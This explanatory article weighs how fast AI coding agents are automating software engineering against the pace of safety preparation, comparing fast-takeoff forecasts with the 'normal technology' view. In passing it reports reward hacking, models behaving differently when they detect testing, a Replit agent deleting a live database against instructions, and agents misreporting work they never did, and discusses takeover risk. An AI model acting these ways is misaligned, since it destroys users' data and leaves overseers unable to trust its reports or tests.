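# How fast AI is automating software engineering, and whether safety preparation keeps up

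## What is being automated, and what preparation means

Software engineering is the work of finding out what a computer program should do, designing it, writing the code, testing it, releasing it, and then repairing and extending it, often for decades. Since about 2021, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken over a growing part of this work. The most capable of them are coding agents, AI models that can carry out a software task over many steps using tools such as a terminal and access to files. People who follow the field closely disagree about how fast AI is changing software engineering in practice, and about whether safety research, company safeguards and law will be ready for what the agents can do.

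### The work and its parts

Writing new code took up only about 11% of the working week for the 484 Microsoft developers surveyed in *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), who reported in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities. Meetings and communication took slightly more, about 12%, while debugging took 9%, design 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The rest went to work such as security compliance, customer support tickets and documentation. Only 8% of the people invited responded, all at one company and during a security campaign there, so the shares may well differ elsewhere.

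The share of time developers spend coding depends even more on how coding is defined than on the sample. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares the 11% with an industry survey in which developers spent over 60% of their time on coding, defined to include related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising working code without changing what it does). A tool that wrote all new code by itself would therefore free about a ninth of the week under the narrow definition, while one that could also debug and refactor would affect most of the week under the broad one.

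Tasks also differ in what makes them hard. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, sort them by how much of a code base a change touches, how difficult the reasoning is, and how much a human steps in. Refactoring usually needs little clever reasoning, but a small change can spread through an entire project, and it is hard to measure whether the resulting code is easier for people to read and extend. Gu and colleagues envision an end state in which humans are left to decide what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs.

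To see where coding agents come in, suppose a customer in California complains that a voucher valid through Friday stopped working on Friday afternoon, and a support worker files a bug report. Someone must then decide whether this is a bug and how urgent it is. The shop may have meant the voucher to expire at midnight London time. These decisions depend on what the shop wants, and people still make most of them.

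From here a coding agent can do the next several steps alone. It reads the report, searches the code for the place where the program compares dates, and writes a small test that reproduces the failure. It changes the comparison, runs the new test and all the old ones, and tries again if any fail. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that others can review before someone merges it into the main version. SWE-bench, an influential test of coding ability, covers roughly these steps. It consists of 2,294 real problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub and uses hidden tests to score each fix (*Merged, Not Measured*, 2026).

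Human and machine work mix most in review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, including 84% of those for documentation and 64% of those for bug fixes like the one above. Some merged pull requests needed human changes first, and a person may not have looked closely at others. Earlier research cited in *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects merged most pull requests from Anthropic's agent Claude Code, but nearly half only after a human had revised them. According to a count cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

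Agents have begun to review code too. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests on which only agents had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only humans had. The agents may have given poor feedback, but people may also have not commented on pull requests they never meant to accept.

After a fix is merged, someone has to release the repaired program, and developers have been slow to hand this step to AI. In a Stack Overflow survey reported in *Tell us what you really really do not want to spend time* (2025), 79% of respondents had no plans to use AI for deployment. The merged fix may also be faulty. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later changes that repaired them. They found such repairs for 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of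 humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times as high for agents. In about 70% of cases, the agent that made the faulty change also repaired it. The pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025, several generations of models ago, so the error rates are probably out of date.

### From completed lines to teams of agents

*From FSE 2009 paper to Copilot and beyond* traces tools that predict the next piece of code to a 2009 research paper on learning from examples in existing code. These tools reached a wide public in June 2021, when GitHub (2021) launched a preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. The programmer remained the author and accepted or rejected each suggestion.

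Chat assistants came next, with ChatGPT in November 2022 and Cursor, a code editor built around an AI model, in March 2023. A programmer could now describe a problem in ordinary language and get back code with an explanation. Agents changed the division of labour again. In the workflow that *AI Coding Assistants 2026* (youngju.dev, 2026) describes, the developer hands over a task, the AI edits files, runs commands and fixes what breaks, and the developer then reviews the result.

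Since early 2026 agents have also worked in teams. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and moved on to the next. After two weeks and just under $20,000 of computing, they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The compiler still needed an existing one for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the code it generated ran slowly, and towards the end new features kept breaking old ones.

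Nine months later Anthropic reported a much larger project. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents over eight days to build one that started up on a laptop.

Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, Lattner thought that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. That fits the voucher case, where the agent could fix the date but could not determine which midnight the shop meant.

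### Why code is easy to train on

AI companies first train a model to predict text, including a great deal of code. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. For code, a project's existing tests can often serve as the scoring rule. A company can take a real project as it stood just before a bug was fixed, ask the model to fix the bug, and run the tests on the result. Grading often takes only minutes and needs no human judge, so the company can repeat the exercise on an enormous scale.

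Few other kinds of work can be checked as quickly and clearly as software. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree then. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that all major general-purpose models were by then trained with reinforcement learning, with striking gains where answers are easy to verify.

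The contrast was still visible a year later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success also varies within software work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

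Automatic tests only approximate what people want. A model may learn to pass them by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A similar problem can occur after training, when the model is in use. Most of Carlini's effort on the compiler project went into improving the tests, because agents working from a faulty test would solve the wrong problem.

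### Benchmarks, saturation and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its launch in November, scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of coding work for agents, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable's immediate predecessor had scored 56.3%.

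A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer tells them apart. Scores then stay flat even if the models are still improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam from 2020. The best model at the time scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and scores can hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

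METR devised a measure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that can cover a much wider range of ability. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The tasks take from seconds to many hours. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

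The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, working on a tidy task with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An employee who knows the code may need far less time for the same change, and much of an employee's work is less tidy. METR therefore rejects the inference that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs.

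Time horizons saturate too. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task set can't show where its ability ends, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Lee cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it was then using. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

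### Safety preparation, and three questions to keep apart

Safety preparation means the research, testing, safeguards, security work, institutions and law that people want in place before a given capability arrives. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they don't. Capability testing assesses what a model could do, including what harm it could cause, preferably before public release. METR and the AI Security Institute were among the outside bodies that tested Fable 5.2 before its release.

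Company safeguards include filters against misuse, limits on access, protection against theft and monitoring of a company's own agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Companies also publish safety frameworks, policies that tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of capability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic reaches one of its thresholds when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

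Other preparation has to happen largely outside the AI companies. Software security means finding and repairing flaws in programs before attackers use them, and coding agents can speed up the work of both defenders and attackers. They also add code that perhaps nobody has checked. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for weaknesses, calls it "a real concern" that programmers may release software they have never personally verified. Workers and employers need time to adjust jobs and training. Laws can bind companies that would not act voluntarily, but legislatures usually take years to pass them, while a company can switch on a new filter in a day.

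Arguments about whether safety preparation keeps up often conflate how fast AI capability grows, how fast its use spreads, and how fast preparation advances. Benchmarks and time horizons are evidence of capability growth, but measuring the spread of use requires asking how much work people hand over to AI. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026. Respondents said that agents had fully written an average of about 47% of their code for work in the previous month. Only around 22% relied on agents for more than four fifths of their code, and this share was about twice as high in East Asia as in Europe. These figures are self-reported, but they show how unevenly developers adopt tools that nearly all of them can buy.

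Models can keep improving while most firms barely change how they work, so capability and adoption are each poor evidence of the other. Adoption in the average firm is also a poor guide to some risks, because an attacker needs only one capable agent, and an AI company can use an unreleased model to build its next one.

Preparation is the hardest of the three to measure, because its parts share no common unit. OpenAI reports that the documented work of its safety and alignment researchers rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That figure measures effort but doesn't show how much safer the models became. A capability threshold allows a more definite test because it pairs a capability with specific safeguards, so outsiders can ask which came first.

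## The view that progress is fast and preparation is behind

Some of the people who follow AI most closely believe that its capabilities are advancing faster than safety preparation, and that the gap will soon grow much faster. They include the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR; and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment for policymakers backed by 30 countries. He and the report's lead writers hold a more cautious version of this view.

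### The argument

These writers differ in emphasis, but together they make a case with five steps.

1. AI systems' ability to write and run code grows exponentially, with the length of task they can finish doubling every few months.
2. Coding is a large part of AI research, because testing an idea about AI usually means writing a program and running it.
3. Progress therefore feeds on itself: better coding agents speed up the research that produces still better agents.
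4. Safeguards, evidence and law move at human speed, because people have to run the studies, agree on standards and pass the bills.
5. The gap between what AI can do and what society is ready for therefore widens.

If capability doubles several times a year and a law takes several years, the gap between progress and preparation widens even if AI does not speed up its own development. If it does, the gap would widen faster. As 80,000 Hours explains, each new model would arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it helps build its successor.

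The AI Futures Project relies most on this loop. It forecasts that AI will take over coding, then all AI research, and then improve itself until it far exceeds human ability, a level known as superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers. Such an AI would train the next models, so a flaw in its aims could carry over into all later models. The update adds that China could probably steal the training recipe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that reliable alignment is only a year or two away, even if AI speeds up safety research, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios'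 *First look* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Cotra also emphasises the loop, but more conditionally. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on METR's study or seen the unredacted version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as expecting that AI systems produced by such a loop could easily overpower humanity in a conflict.

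Mowshowitz thinks the lack of preparation matters more than the exact date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. But if it arrives then, he writes, "I have not seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well." His argument therefore depends only on a substantial chance of very fast progress. He also rejects any plan that fails if AI takes longer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies and governments must prepare for a slowdown before they need one, because by then they may be unable to coordinate.

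In their October 2025 article, Bengio and his coauthors focus mainly on evidence. They write that capabilities are improving rapidly and are difficult to assess in time, and their argument does not rely on a feedback loop.

These writers did not form their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's November article, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecast draws most heavily on the METR study. Mother Jones describes their community as a small world and reports that most people in it still expect the extreme risks to be years rather than months away.

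People who hold this view also concede that automating coding is not the same as automating research. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with other parts of AI research. Doubling the speed of coding does not double the speed of research, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Someone must also choose which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call research taste. The group's November forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste.

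### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the scenario, coding agents work more like employees by mid-2025. They take instructions through workplace chat and sometimes save hours or days, but they remain unreliable. By the end of 2025 OpenBrain has a model that is especially good at helping with AI research, and by the end of 2026 AI makes the software side of that research 1.9 times as fast. AI fully automates coding in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year.

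Not all the authors thought this was the most likely course of events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that they were trading plausibility against detail, and that the dates resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform human coders was 2030.

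AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a forecasting survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year, when the result was 81%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The descriptions of coding agents also held up well, and AI Futures Project thought that real agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected.

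How well the scenario did depends on which predictions count most. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% as large as predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled up the average. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research, which matters more to the argument.

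By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the apparent improvement may come from a change of method, since the project had dropped older predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores it had got wrong. One of the scenario's failed predictions supports the project's worry about preparation. In the scenario, OpenBrain had by then protected itself against major criminal groups and disloyal insiders. The project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet reached that standard overall, though their protection of the models themselves might be better.

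### How the forecasts have moved

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and have moved them earlier since. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, called the scenario's logic thin in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and wrote that Kokotajlo, too, now thought human-level general AI unlikely this decade. A year later Kokotajlo was again forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027.

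The AI Futures Project has used two main milestones. It defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The harder milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
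|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the November update | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the April revision. New METR measurements had persuaded the forecasters that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage with 80% reliability, from three years to about one. Kokotajlo's change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could have settled.

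In August the group added a method based on *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The simplest version assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that *u* would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 would add almost a year. Forecasts based on time horizons and on revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods, and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

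The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of this in their model had been below 4%. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

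These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the simulations in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the date is too early, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also had no firm explanation for why their earlier model had failed.

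Cotra also clearly erred in the opposite direction from the SWE-bench miss. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 by December. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the best time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

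The results on individual tasks persuaded Cotra more than that very uncertain estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, although it did only four of them reliably. She also argued that a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to divide up projects of any size and keep making progress on them. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project.

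### Why the International AI Safety Report needed an early update

The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. Its first Key Update followed in October because, Bengio and colleagues explained, the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report. By the autumn, models trained to reason through problems, which were new in January, were in everyday use, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so anyone tracking only the size of training runs would have missed much of the change.

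Evidence about AI's effects takes even longer to arrive than evidence about its abilities. People first have to fit a new tool into their work, any effect on productivity then takes time to appear, and researchers need more time to collect and analyse the data. By October 2025 more than half of professional developers on Stack Overflow reported using AI tools regularly, but the evidence on productivity was still mixed. Testing a model before release can give earlier warning, but Bengio and colleagues noted that some models could recognise when they were being tested and changed their behaviour.

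However, AI companies sometimes add safeguards before the evidence arrives. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against misuse for biological or other weapons, before they could establish whether the models made such misuse easier. Late evidence holds legislators back more, because they usually have to persuade others before they can act.

### The step that critics reject

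Critics have challenged several parts of the argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the forecasts of exponential growth in coding ability, because the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Critics most often object to the idea that progress will feed on itself until AI reaches superintelligence.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that people who expect slower progress usually dispute that automated research would lead to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. An AI could outperform every human AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. METR studied only the speed of AI development at Anthropic, so its findings can't show whether automated research would have this broader effect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments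 probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. Other critics cited by Mother Jones note that recent gains have depended on huge increases in money and computing that may not continue, and that OpenAI found only a small acceleration in its own models' progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI research is likely to be fully automated from the question of how strong the feedback loop will be. The loop is strong enough for an intelligence explosion only if AI's contribution keeps accelerating progress even when computing power stays fixed. Davidson sees the METR findings as strong evidence that AI research will be automated sooner, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. If Tadepalli's doubts prove right, institutions in fields where AI lacks data would have longer to prepare, but software security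 would not, because AI is already strongest at coding.

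## The view that real work changes more slowly than the charts suggest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think it will take decades to transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their view. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, will spread through society much as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should keep control of it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI's effect on mental work to that of earlier technologies on mechanical work.

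Gary Marcus, the technology writer Ramez Naam and the commentator Richard Hanania also think that charts of AI capability give a misleading picture of the near future. Marcus and Naam question the charts themselves, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if the charts were right.

### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies build on it and the spread of those products through society. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with software. The language model comes first, then the AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps with AI. The last stage is adaptation, when organisations and laws may have to change too.

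According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, each stage has its own limits on speed. Developing new methods takes computing power, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. Products have to work in conditions that developers can't fully simulate. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only put more of them on real roads as they became safer. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

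Once a product works, people still have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of all working hours. Organisations change even more slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and hired and trained them differently.

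A better model does not remove most of these limits. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

Software engineering is a hard test for this argument, because it has few regulatory barriers and its workers took up AI very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They think AI has shortened the second part and left the other two largely unchanged. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. In the part of the study on mobile apps, use of the apps did not increase. Lines of code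 and releases are both imperfect measures, since agents may write more code than a task needs and releases vary greatly in size, but these flaws alone can't explain such a wide gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that this will last is less secure. They argue that once AI can make a decision, that decision stops giving a company an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. This assumes there will always be harder decisions that people make better than AI. They also expect teams to keep checking what they deliver, and regard cases of unsupervised agents deleting databases as rare. But in the count cited earlier, most of the agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Many of those may have been for unimportant projects, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often people leave agents unsupervised in high-stakes work.

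### Why small error rates add up

Even a very capable agent may be hard to use without supervision. Suppose a task has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish correctly 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

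The same arithmetic can also make progress look sudden. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 82%. An agent that was useless for a job in spring could therefore be worth using by autumn after a seemingly small improvement.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls reliability the key problem with generative AI, and objects that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success. An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent that passes every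 task half the time scores 0, although both succeed 50% of the time overall. The first is much easier to use, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They published in February 2026, so their results do not cover the current leading models.

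### When agents can test and retry

Agents can check their own work, but how much this helps depends on how many failures they catch. In the twenty-step example, suppose a test catches every failed step and the agent retries it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the chance of finishing the whole task rises from 36% to 95%. If the test catches only half of the failures, the chance rises to just 59%.

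This reply holds when errors are easy to detect and undo. Much of coding meets both conditions, as the voucher example did. The second attempt must also have a real chance of succeeding, so retrying does not help with tasks that a model fails every time.

Some errors are easy to detect but hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Tests would reveal such a mistake at once, but without a backup, trying again could not restore the data.

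Other errors are hard to detect. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 scientific papers following up on work by researchers at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the researchers had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

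Even when agents detect a problem, they may not fix it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. When the agents reviewed their own work, they found many of the faults that human experts later raised, but they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. The experts rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

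Companies can make retrying safe for more kinds of work by keeping backups, letting agents practise on copies of real systems, and giving them access only to what they need. But each company has to do this for its own systems, which is one reason products spread more slowly than models improve.

### What market indicators show

Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. Markets are appealing as evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong, while people who work in AI may gain from exaggerating its prospects. Economic statistics also seem to support the normal-technology view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) summarises the journalist Derek Thompson's case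 that the economy still looked normal, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and employment and wages rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

Statistics like these describe the recent past, so they are poor evidence about a change that has not yet happened. If the AI Futures Project is right, most of them could look ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives. Market prices are more informative because they depend on what investors expect. If most investors thought that AI would soon make everyone far richer, or kill everyone, they would have little reason to save, so long-term interest rates should be much higher.

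But investors have missed large changes that were already under way. US share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down the city of Wuhan to contain Covid-19, then fell by about a third in less than five weeks. Investors also cannot profit from predicting a catastrophe that kills them, so prices may understate that risk. Calm markets are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors do not expect an imminent transformation, but much weaker evidence about whether there is a one in five chance of it. A chance of that size would be enough for Mowshowitz's argument that society should prepare now.

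A critic told Hanania that measures of AI capability show exponential growth and so point to very short timelines. Hanania replied by citing Naam's comparison with company data.

### Useful tools, disputed methods

People who hold this view disagree about how good the technology is. Narayanan and Kapoor found it odd that OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 won them supporters, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. Naam calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive but thinks they are growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

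Marcus doubts the approach itself. He calls Claude Code "a real advance", but attributes much of the recent progress to conventional software around the model, such as tools that run code and check the results. He expects these methods to work less well where answers can't be formally verified. He also warns against extending growth curves indefinitely, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not go on to weigh a trillion pounds. The source of the gains doesn't matter to an employer who wants working code, but if Marcus is right about it, success in coding is weak evidence that AI will soon master work that is harder to check.

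In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that Claude Code really is revolutionising programming. He doubts that it will soon lead to AI scientists, because a model largely stops learning when its training ends, whereas human scientists keep building up intuitions as they run experiments.

Because of these differences, different evidence would change each person's mind. A model that kept learning on the job would remove Lee's main objection and might answer some of Marcus's. That alone would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they would have to reconsider if ordinary firms reorganised themselves around AI within a year or two.

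### Claims that 2026 has overtaken

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real-world software engineering "appears to be modest" and that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. By June 2026 they were calling adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid" and said AI had already compressed most of the execution. Their original claim now holds, at most, for the amount of finished software that reaches users.

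The essay also predicted that there would be relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI far outperforms people, as it does in chess. Mathematics now looks like a major exception, since AI has settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. That does not refute the essay's two specific predictions, that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

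Their position on AI that improves itself has softened too. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that their argument would hold even if it happened. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

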